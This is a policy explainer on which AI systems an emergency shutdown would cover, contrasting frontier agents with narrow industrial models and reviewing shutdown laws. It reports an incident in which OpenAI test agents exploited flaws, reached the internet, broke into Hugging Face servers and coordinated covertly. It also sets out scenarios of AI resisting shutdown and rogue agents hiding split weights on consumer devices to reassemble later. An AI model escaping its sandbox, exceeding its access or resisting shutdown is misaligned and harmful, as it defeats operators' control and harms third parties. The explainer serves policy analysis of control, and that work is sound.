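# Which AI Systems an Emergency Shutdown Would Target: Frontier General Models and Narrow Embedded Machine Learning

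## What would an emergency AI shutdown stop, and what kinds of AI are running?

An emergency AI shutdown is an urgent stop of AI systems, ordered by a company or government that judges it too dangerous to leave them running. The means of stopping them is popularly called a "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 policy explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, compares it with the safety instrumented systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous.

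A factory's emergency switch stops the machines in the building. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that such a switch for AI is still more an aspiration than a reality. Part of the difficulty is that "AI" covers a chatbot, a program that can break into servers, and a small model in a water plant that flags an overheating pump. Feldgoise and colleagues note that a shutdown could disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and that broader shutdowns may do more harm to bystanders. Whoever orders a shutdown therefore has to specify which systems to turn off.

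### The July 2026 incident

Emergency AI shutdown became a pressing issue for governments in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI models escaped from a test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models worked as agents, which can take actions on a computer as well as answer questions.

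OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report on the incident. On 8 July, agents began exploiting a flaw in an internal software-package service, which let them reach the public internet. There they found exposed login credentials for users of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, ran their own code on 41 server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff connected the alert to the break-in on 20 July, and the company disclosed the incident on 21 July.

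Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models were trying to get the answers to the test, "going to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". A model pursuing a narrow goal can still have broad abilities. These agents chained several flaws together, moved between two companies' networks and shared what they found. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board.

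OpenAI's response was a small emergency shutdown that targeted one family of research models and left the company's products available. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the evaluation from running. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family. Two days later they stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it, and on 29 July they shut down one more saved version that they had missed. The shutdown took nine days even though the models were in OpenAI's own buildings and it had full access to its own records. OpenAI had also passed up an earlier chance on 27 June, when its responders traced odd network activity to the same kind of evaluation and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

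In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI rebuilt its alarm system. An AI monitor now alerts staff to agents that look dangerous, and staff must pause an agent unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

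Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the bill. The subject came up again in September, when an Anthropic researcher resigned over the risk to human survival and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. Hall reports that within days, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had raised the idea of mandatory kill switches.

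California's governor, Gavin Newsom, then issued an executive order on AI safety that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years before (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The proposals under consideration include an emergency shutoff "for frontier models" (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*). The UK government, by contrast, had rejected calls for a kill switch, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026).

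These proposals respond to the fear of "loss of control", in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that refers to "an autonomous, general-purpose AI". That definition excludes a model that monitors a pump. But it settles only how the term is used, and the models it excludes share much of their technology with the ones it covers.

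### Frontier models and narrow models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "general-purpose" for models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks rather than one specific function. A narrow model is a machine-learning model built for one task, such as forecasting electricity demand or detecting a failing pump.

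Frontier general models and narrow embedded systems both learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Many of both are neural networks, in which numbers pass through layers of connected nodes. Training adjusts the strengths of those connections, called weights, until the output improves. The two kinds differ in what developers put into them and what they produce, not in their basic mathematics.

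Training a frontier model starts with billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then refine the model with further training. A narrow model usually learns from records of the process it will serve, such as a few years of pressure readings or hourly demand, and the finished model can be small enough to run on an industrial controller.

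A model's training determines the range of tasks it can do. A frontier model can write code, summarise a contract and plan a trip. A demand forecaster returns a number, and a fault detector returns a score or a label. Some models fall between these two groups. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, covers only one subject and is not an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still counts it as general-purpose, because scientists can adapt models of that type to several tasks.

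The July incident is most relevant to how the two kinds of AI differ in planning and acting. Developers add software, known as scaffolding, to a general-purpose model so that it can plan ahead, pursue goals and use tools. The resulting system can work out steps that nobody listed for it. A narrow model has no means of deciding to do anything other than its task. Some narrow models do help to balance loads or hold equipment in a safe state, however, so a bad output can move a physical valve.

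Scaffolding also distinguishes a system from a model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. Many industrial systems combine narrow models and ordinary software with a general-purpose model. If a shutdown order names a system, every part of it stops. If the order names only a model, the rest of the system may keep running, provided that an older model, a fixed rule or a person can take over.

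### Where the models run

Inference means running a trained model to get outputs. A ban on training would leave existing models running, so an emergency shutdown also has to stop inference, which is harder to find than training. Colgan and colleagues observe that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could train it.

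A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and customers reach it over a network through an application programming interface, or API. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how this difference affected the company's study of the July attack. Its staff first sent the attackers' logs to hosted frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers. The providers' filters did not apply to the downloaded model, and a shutdown order addressed only to providers would likewise not stop models that people run on their own machines.

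Most narrow models of concern here run in or near operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that monitor and move physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance sorts uses of AI in OT by the Purdue Model, a common way of ranking a site's computers from the machinery up to the office.

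| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection or load balancing |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Early signs of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office work and data analysis |

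CISA describes predictive machine learning as typical of levels 0 to 3 and large language models as typical of levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This separation is helpful for anyone drafting a shutdown order, but CISA doesn't present it as a rule that operators must follow.

Read literally, an order to stop all AI would disable some working emergency shutdown systems. The same CISA guidance uses a definition from US law that covers any machine-based system making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Among AI systems without machine learning, CISA counts ladder logic (the rule-based programming of ordinary industrial controllers) and a class of safety instrumented systems, the devices that halt a refinery in an emergency.

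### Five reference cases

Five invented cases mark out the range between a pump monitor and a rogue agent. They are illustrations, not accounts of real installations.

Case A is a small anomaly detection model running on the plant controller that starts and stops a pump. It was trained on that pump's past pressure and vibration, and it flags unusual readings to the operator. It has no internet connection.

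Case B is a cloud-hosted model that forecasts electricity demand. Every hour, a grid operator sends weather and consumption data to a vendor, whose model returns the expected demand for the next day. The model is as narrow as the one in case A, but it runs in a commercial data centre that may also house frontier models.

Case C is an open-weight language model running on a utility's own servers. When a storm sets off hundreds of alarms, the model summarizes them in a paragraph for the control room. It cannot send commands to equipment, and no outside provider can switch it off.

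Case D is a set of software agents that review planned power-line outages. They collect maintenance requests, run ordinary grid-simulation software, and call a hosted frontier model to look for conflicts and draft a recommendation. An engineer approves or rejects each recommendation.

Case E is a frontier model acting as an autonomous agent in a data centre. It works for days on an open-ended task, writes and runs its own code, and holds credentials for other systems. OpenAI's research model in July 2026 was a real example.

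An order against E clearly would not cover A. The two have little in common beyond the label "AI", and stopping the pump monitor would do nothing to contain the agent. The other three are harder cases. B is narrow, but it could lose power or network access if the authorities cut off a whole data centre to stop E. C does one modest job with a model that could do many others, and whether it counts as a frontier model depends on where the threshold is set. D relies on a hosted frontier model, possibly the one named in the order, for work that a grid operator may depend on.

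Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left several matters "dangerously unclear", including what a kill switch "shuts off". For these cases, the questions are whether a halt aimed at E must also cover B, C or D, and on what grounds an order could leave any of them running.

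## Does the danger that justifies a shutdown extend to narrow models?

The case for an emergency shutdown rests on a particular kind of danger. If a pump monitor or a demand forecaster does not pose that danger, an order that stops it needs some other justification. The argument for sparing narrow models runs as follows:

1. An AI system justifies an emergency shutdown if it can pursue goals its operators did not intend, resist their attempts to stop it, or spread to other machines.
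2. Doing any of this takes generality, planning and autonomy. The system must handle many kinds of task, work out steps in advance, and act without a person approving each one.
3. A demand forecaster has none of these properties.
4. The danger that justifies a shutdown therefore gives no reason to stop the demand forecaster.

These steps combine the views of several authors, most of whom were writing about which systems to build or prepare for, not about how to word a shutdown order.

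Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that gives a reason to expect a machine to resist shutdown. A machine with the goal of fetching coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way. If it is intelligent enough to understand this, it has a reason to disable its off switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Almost any other goal would have the same effect. But the reasoning only applies to a machine that can represent its own shutdown and act to prevent it. The forecaster in case B can't foresee being switched off or do anything to stop it.

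### Definitions of loss of control

Most published definitions of loss of control cover only general-purpose or advanced systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. It lists evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans among the abilities that would make this possible. The RAND definition mentioned earlier comes from *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). It requires that human oversight fail to constrain the AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

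A pump monitor falls outside the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition of loss of control because it isn't general-purpose and because the operator can easily regain control by disconnecting it and reading the gauges. The difficulty of regaining control is a more useful test for a shutdown order than generality, because it doesn't depend on what anyone calls the system.

A much wider definition of loss of control comes from a US bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, quoted by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The bill applies to any "artificial intelligence system", and its list of qualifying behaviour includes acting contrary to programming and operating beyond the intended scope, and ends with unpredictable behaviour "so as to be harmful to humanity". It is unclear whether those last words limit the whole list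 or only the final item. If they limit only the final item, a forecasting model that returned bad figures in an unprecedented heat wave could count as a loss of control. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such scenarios are, so the loose wording matters less there than it would in a shutdown order.

Stix and colleagues found so little agreement among definitions of loss of control that they proposed degrees of it instead. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on two scales: severity, meaning how many people an event harms and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction.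 Most failures of a narrow model would be deviations. Stix and colleagues warn that without a clear definition of loss of control, people may raise false alarms over such events.

Even for general-purpose agents, the evidence of loss-of-control risk is disputed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review published in October, finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, though it supports continued monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the risk as more serious, citing systems that already use limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. It recommends tracking early signs such as autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown. A narrow model such as a demand forecaster has no means of doing either, so the case for loss-of-control risk is much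 weaker there.

### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) gives the fullest account of why only some AI systems pose the danger. Aguirre attributes it to the combination of three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). The essay argues against building systems that have all three at or above the level of top human experts, and in favour of "Tool AI" that stays under human control.

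In a later chapter of the essay, *Engineering the future*, Aguirre considers systems with only one of the properties the least problematic. For example, a bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo is highly capable. Systems with two of the properties are more widely useful but riskier, and Aguirre expects that managing them will take major effort. Aguirre accepts that tools can do harm, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. Both can injure people, but only the tiger is inherently unsafe.

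The models in cases A and B may each be very good at a single task, but that gives them at most one of the three properties. The language model in case C is general but cannot send commands. The agents in case D use a model that is both general and capable, but an engineer approves or rejects each recommendation. Only case E combines all three properties. On Aguirre's account, C and D call for careful management, and a shutdown is meant for systems like E.

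The account needs some adjustment before it can guide an emergency order, because Aguirre was proposing limits on what companies may build and set a very high bar for full artificial general intelligence. In March 2025 Aguirre listed no existing system that met it. Agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although no one had first established that they matched top experts in every field. Waiting for such a finding would delay an order too long, so the order would have to treat the three properties as matters of degree.

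Scaffolding also makes it easy to add autonomy to a general model. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio warned of this in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, when language models still had little or no agency, and considered goal-driven systems the most likely to go rogue. The model in case C could become more like case E if someone gave it tools and credentials. A demand forecaster with the same scaffolding would still produce only demand forecasts. This is a good reason to treat C differently from A even while both do equally modest jobs.

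### What the argument overstates

Step 2 of the argument is too strong, because ordinary computer worms spread between machines without general intelligence. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a possible swarm of self-replicating agents across cloud servers and consumer devices. Each would be unsophisticated, but together they would be hard to eradicate.

A narrow system can also learn to avoid being stopped, at least within its own task. Conitzer cites experiments in which researchers trained game-playing agents to seek out novelty. Dying in the game only sent the agents back to the start, but they learned to avoid it because the start had become too familiar to earn them much reward. They learned this without general intelligence or any concept of an off switch.

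These agents could protect themselves only by making moves in a game. Whether a model poses this danger therefore depends on which actions it can take and whether any of them affect its own operation. Stix and colleagues make a similar point about AI systems in general when they recommend limiting a system's "affordances" (its opportunities to affect the world) and its permissions. A narrow controller that could install software or override a safety trip would deserve close attention. A forecaster that can only return a number does not pose this particular danger, because its actions are so limited. A model's narrowness is only a rough sign of such a limit, so engineers would have to check step 3 for each type of model.

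### Failure and resistance

In a heat wave unlike any in its training data, a demand forecasting model might still underestimate demand by a wide margin and leave the grid operator with too little generation ready. But it won't try to get around a correction. If staff disconnect it, it stays disconnected, and they can use an older model or their own estimate while they find the fault. Switching the model off for this purpose is a repair, even if it lasts a week.

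A system that resists correction has to be handled differently. Gruetzemacher distinguishes "accidental" loss of control, which arises from interactions between systems, from "adversarial" loss of control, in which an AI intentionally works against the people trying to stop it. An adversarial system adapts to each countermeasure. It might leave dormant copies of itself that restart when the network comes back, so Gruetzemacher would keep every measure in place until the authorities have verified that the threat is gone. A slow or partial stop gives such a system time to prepare, which makes a broad, urgent shutdown worth considering despite the damage it does.

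General-purpose models often fail without resisting correction. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice needs to be corrected or recalled, and its provider can do either. The severity of the harm doesn't by itself determine whether an emergency shutdown is justified, either. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions" and argue that malfunctions could cause loss of control even if researchers solved alignment. If a malfunctioning system is doing serious damage and its operators can't reach it in time, the authorities may have to cut it off before it can be repaired. People already on site can stop most embedded narrow models.

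### Tampered controllers

A dangerous general system could do physical harm by acting through narrow ones. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) suggests that a rogue AI able to threaten humanity might be highly integrated with key systems, letting it act in both the digital and the physical world. Such an AI might change a pump controller's settings, replace the model running on it, or feed it false pressure readings. The pump model would then be suspect, even though it had no dangerous abilities of its own.

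This is a real problem, but machine learning does not cause it, since an intruder who can rewrite the controller's ordinary rule-based program can move the same valve. If operators removed the anomaly detector but left the network connection in place, the intruder would still have a way in and they would have one less way to notice. They would do better to disconnect the controller from outside networks, compare its software with a trusted copy, and run the pump by hand if the two differ. If someone has altered the model itself, the operators should stop and reload it.

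The same reply applies to hidden copies. Gruetzemacher imagines a rogue agent that splits its weights among consumer devices and leaves behind a small program to monitor the news and reassemble the agent when the authorities are reported to be relaxing their measures. The devices could store the weights without running any AI of their own, and would need only storage space and a network connection. A search for hidden copies would therefore have to cover ordinary computers too, and a ban on narrow models would do little to help it.

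The scenarios that Vermeer and Gruetzemacher describe support a power to isolate and inspect particular equipment, whether or not it uses machine learning. Neither author concludes that governments should switch off narrow models as a class.

### Hazardous narrow tools

Some specialised models are dangerous for reasons unrelated to loss of control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. A tool that helps a scientist design a useful protein might also help someone design a harmful one. It needs no plans or goals, because the person using it supplies them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise observes that people can cause severe harm by misusing systems with little autonomy.

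Biological tools are therefore a counterexample to any general claim that narrow AI is safe. But it doesn't follow that an order against a rogue agent should cover them, let alone demand forecasters. The usual remedies for misuse are to control who can get the tool and to investigate those who abuse it. Aguirre wants to keep most narrow AI but also calls for strong restrictions on the public release of powerful systems that could help people make weapons.

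An emergency could still justify stopping a biological tool. If investigators found that a rogue agent was sending requests to a protein-design service, they would have good reason to suspend the service at once. Their reason would be what the agent could do with that service, which would not justify suspending a model that predicts tomorrow's electricity use.

### Cascading failures

Narrow systems can also cause trouble together that none would cause alone. In a financial flash crash, trading programs react to one another's sales faster than people can step in. Gruetzemacher uses this as the model for a "cascade event", a feedback loop or spreading failure among AI systems that outpaces human oversight. None of the systems involved needs to have a strategy. Sienicki and Sienicki add that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure,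 and that even quite limited systems can be hard to control when deployed at scale.

This objection weakens the original argument more than the others do, because it describes a need for urgent intervention that involves no planning or resistance by an AI system. It also exposes a tension in Gruetzemacher's framework, which adopts the definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That definition covers only general-purpose systems, but a flash crash doesn't require one. Gruetzemacher wants national regulators to have authority to order emergency shutdowns of AI systems across sectors in accidental cases, and read literally, that authority could cover narrow models.

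However, Gruetzemacher recommends a much milder remedy than a society-wide halt. It is a circuit breaker, set up beforehand, that automatically separates the interacting systems and allows a quick reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and grid equipment disconnects when the frequency strays too far. These breakers respond to a measured quantity and apply to whatever is connected, whether it runs on machine learning or fixed rules. Once the loop is broken, engineers can examine the individual systems and restart them. A cascade among demand forecasters would justify pausing the forecasters involved, but not a pump monitor that is not part of it.

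Gradual dependence on AI is harder to fit into this scheme. The Singapore Consensus counts passively ceding control to AI as loss of control, and Gruetzemacher describes a "slow capture" in which people gradually lose the skills and institutions they would need to manage without AI. Narrow models could contribute to both. But a sudden shutdown would be a poor remedy, since people would lose the models after forgetting how to work without them. Training staff and maintaining fallbacks would address the problem directly.

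### Not knowing which systems are affected

Each of these replies assumes that the authorities can find the system they need to stop, which they might not have been able to do in July 2026. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, describes OpenAI's models as roaming the internet unchecked for four days.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise that tested how officials might cope with this kind of uncertainty. Participants acted as senior US national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue agent or someone else. Many thought that if a rogue agent was responsible, it might already have spread too far for an effective response.

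Gruetzemacher goes further and does not assume that responders can identify the affected systems or the infrastructure those systems depend on. Gruetzemacher writes that indiscriminate disruption of infrastructure "may be necessary, if not likely". At the most extreme level, that would mean shutting down power and production and accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse.

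Uncertainty of this kind can justify widening the order to machines that could run the rogue agent, since investigators who don't know where it is running have reason to suspect any of them. A server in the data centre that hosts case B might be one of them, whatever its owner says it is doing. The small controller in case A could not run a frontier model, and it has no internet connection through which an agent could use it remotely, so investigators could rule it out early. The forecaster might go down for a time because of where it runs, while its server waited for an inspection. Its operator could restart it once the server was cleared or the model had been moved to a clean one.

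### Narrow models in the response

A shutdown order that covered narrow models could also disable tools that people need to fight the rogue system. Vermeer's RAND paper examines the most ambitious use of such tools, which is to deploy "tool AI" against a rogue AI that has spread around the world. The paper defines tool AI as narrow models whose agency has been removed or restricted, and considers this option alongside a global internet shutdown and an electromagnetic pulse.

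Vermeer describes two such tools. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto machines the rogue AI was using and take up computing power it could otherwise use. A "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI on each system and remove it. The hunter might have an advantage because its operators could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power wherever it could. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the paper's other options and less destructive to infrastructure, but also highly speculative.

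These proposals don't fit the paper's definition of tool AI very well. Digital vermin would need to break into computers, modify themselves and adapt to a hostile opponent. Ideally they would have a kill switch, but Vermeer suggests that designers might leave it out because the rogue AI could exploit it. A hunter/killer would have to be strong enough to defeat the rogue AI while remaining under human control, and Vermeer doubts that it could be both. Software that spreads by itself and may have no off switch is a candidate for a shutdown under the first step of the argument for sparing narrow models. Gruetzemacher thinks such tools would be more useful for clearing out a rogue AI after it has been contained, because they can't quickly cut off the computing power and networks it depends on.

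The case for an exemption is stronger for more ordinary tools. Participants in RAND's exercise named rapid AI and cyber analysis as one of three priorities for responding to a rogue agent, along with tougher infrastructure and a plan made in advance. A model that flags unusual network traffic could help responders trace the agent's movements. The anomaly detector in case A could alert a plant operator to a pump behaving strangely after someone had tampered with its controller. An order to stop all AI would switch these detectors off when their warnings were most useful.

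### Who would stop all machine learning?

No serious author appears to defend stopping all machine learning, and even people who want to halt frontier development would allow other kinds of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances in capability while preserving access to current, safe applications. The website for Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* likewise says that people shouldn't prevent AI systems in general from being built and used, because of their "tremendous benefit". In Congress, Lieu has described the aim of a federal kill switch as shutting down "rogue AI models", the German broadcaster DW reported.

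Gruetzemacher comes closest to accepting a total stop, since cutting the power to a region would also shut down every narrow model there that lacked a backup supply. But losing the narrow models would be a side effect, like losing lighting and water pumps, and Gruetzemacher would cut the power only if humanity's disempowerment were imminent.

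## Where do laws and bills draw the line?

An official who signs a shutdown order has to work with the powers and definitions that the law provides. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Perez counts just three that provide a way to stop a system while it is running: the European Union's AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese law. The United States has no federal equivalent, though members of Congress have proposed several.

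### The European Union's two categories

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for models and for systems. The rules for models apply to general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as models that display significant generality. If training such a model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that it carries "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as carrying systemic risk. The demand forecaster in case B does only one thing, so it could not fall into this category however much computing power was used to train it.

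The rules for systems depend on what people use them for. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system "high-risk", whatever the size of the model. One entry covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, describes these components as directly protecting infrastructure or people without being necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples include systems that monitor water pressure.

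The pump monitor in case A comes close to that example. The forecaster in case B is harder to classify. It helps a grid operator schedule generation and doesn't directly protect anything, but a bad enough forecast could lead to a blackout. The Act doesn't treat a system on the list as high-risk if its provider documents that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

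The EU's definition of "high-risk AI" would therefore be a poor fit for a shutdown order. An order that used it could switch off a water plant's pressure alarm and leave the agent in case E running, because Annex III does not list writing code in a data centre.

Different authorities deal with the two categories. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that fails to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026. This year's amendments to the Act did not change that date, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions.

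The measures in Article 93 all concern a model's availability on the market, so they suit a commercial product such as GPT-5.6 Sol better than an unreleased research model like the one behind most of the July break-in. The article does not mention utilities or other customers that depend on the model, but the Commission may act only where "necessary and appropriate", so it can take them into account.

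National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product safety rules, hold the power over systems. If a system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules, the authority gives the operator no more than 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it, and must impose restrictions itself if the operator fails to act. It can also demand changes to a high-risk system that follows the rules but is still dangerous. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system already in use, so an authority could use this procedure to take a faulty pump monitor out of service, but it would act on one product at a time and over days or weeks.

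Private organisations control the faster ways to stop a system. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". Article 26 requires an organisation that uses such a system to suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Perez points out that no public authority has the power to press the stop button.

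These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments now in force, moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, including the stop-button requirement and the duty to suspend (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). AI in regulated products such as machinery has until August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. For most of 2027, the Commission will be able to withdraw a frontier model from the European market, while a water company will have no duty under the Act to make its pump monitor stoppable.

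A general-purpose model inside a utility can fall under both sets of rules. If the utility in case C began using its language model to decide which alarms needed an emergency response, the model might become part of a safety component. The utility could then become the legal provider of a high-risk system because it had changed the model's purpose, and the model's developer would still have its own duties. The utility's downloaded copy would keep working if the Commission withdrew the model from the market, and other users could keep using the model if the national authority disabled the utility's system.

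### Laws that start from the harm

The Korean and Vietnamese laws have no frontier threshold. Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has had an emergency shutdown clause since 2020, before ChatGPT was released. It lets the head of any central government agency require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". Recipients of the request must comply unless they have good cause to refuse. Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, lets the responsible agencies suspend or recall a system after a serious incident.

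Both laws could reach a narrow model in a water plant, but only if that model had put people in danger, and the order would not shut down a pump monitor nearby. Neither law needs an exemption for narrow models, because each order has to identify a harm and the system responsible. Such orders work less well when officials fear an agent that has not yet hurt anyone, or don't know where it is running. Perez also doubts that Korea's power would work in an emergency, because the law spreads it across the whole central government without setting up any institution to use it.

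China's 2023 rules for generative AI let regulators suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct violations or the circumstances are serious. Perez describes the rules as built to control information. They apply to services that generate text, images and other content for the public, so they don't cover a load balancer in a substation.

Officials can already stop narrow automated systems under transport laws that don't mention AI. Perez cites a Texas statute under which the state must restrict, suspend or revoke the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is not in safe operational condition. In March 2019, the US Department of Transportation grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automated flight-control software had a role in two fatal crashes. The order applied to the aircraft, so nobody had to decide whether the software counted as AI. Regulators can therefore act against a dangerous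 narrow model in a vehicle or aircraft even if an AI shutdown law doesn't cover it.

### American law in force

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators rewrote in March 2026 to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law would cover the models in cases A and B, which are too narrow and were trained with too little computing power.

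The California and New York laws both require developers to report critical safety incidents, including when a model deceives its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Perez finds no authority in either law to interrupt the model during or after such an incident. The state can penalise a developer for breaking the rules, by up to $1 million in California and $3 million in New York, according to *A View From DC*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

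At the federal level, President Trump's Executive Order 14,409 of June 2026 set up voluntary government access to frontier models before release. It states that the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which company executives signed in September, recommends internal controls and outside audits but contains nothing about halting a system. When the Commerce Department wanted to restrict two Anthropic models in June, it had to use export controls.

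### What the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would be the first American law to give a public authority power over a running AI system. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. Lieu's office also published a print of the text dated 13 July. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January.

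The bill would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, the agency that led the guidance on AI in operational technology. The power would apply to a "covered technology", which the bill defines as an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices.

The amount of training a dollar threshold allows depends on the price of computing. If an hour on a rented AI chip costs $2, and the chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. That comes to about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is between the EU's threshold and California's. If the price fell by half, a developer could do twice as much training before reaching the dollar threshold.

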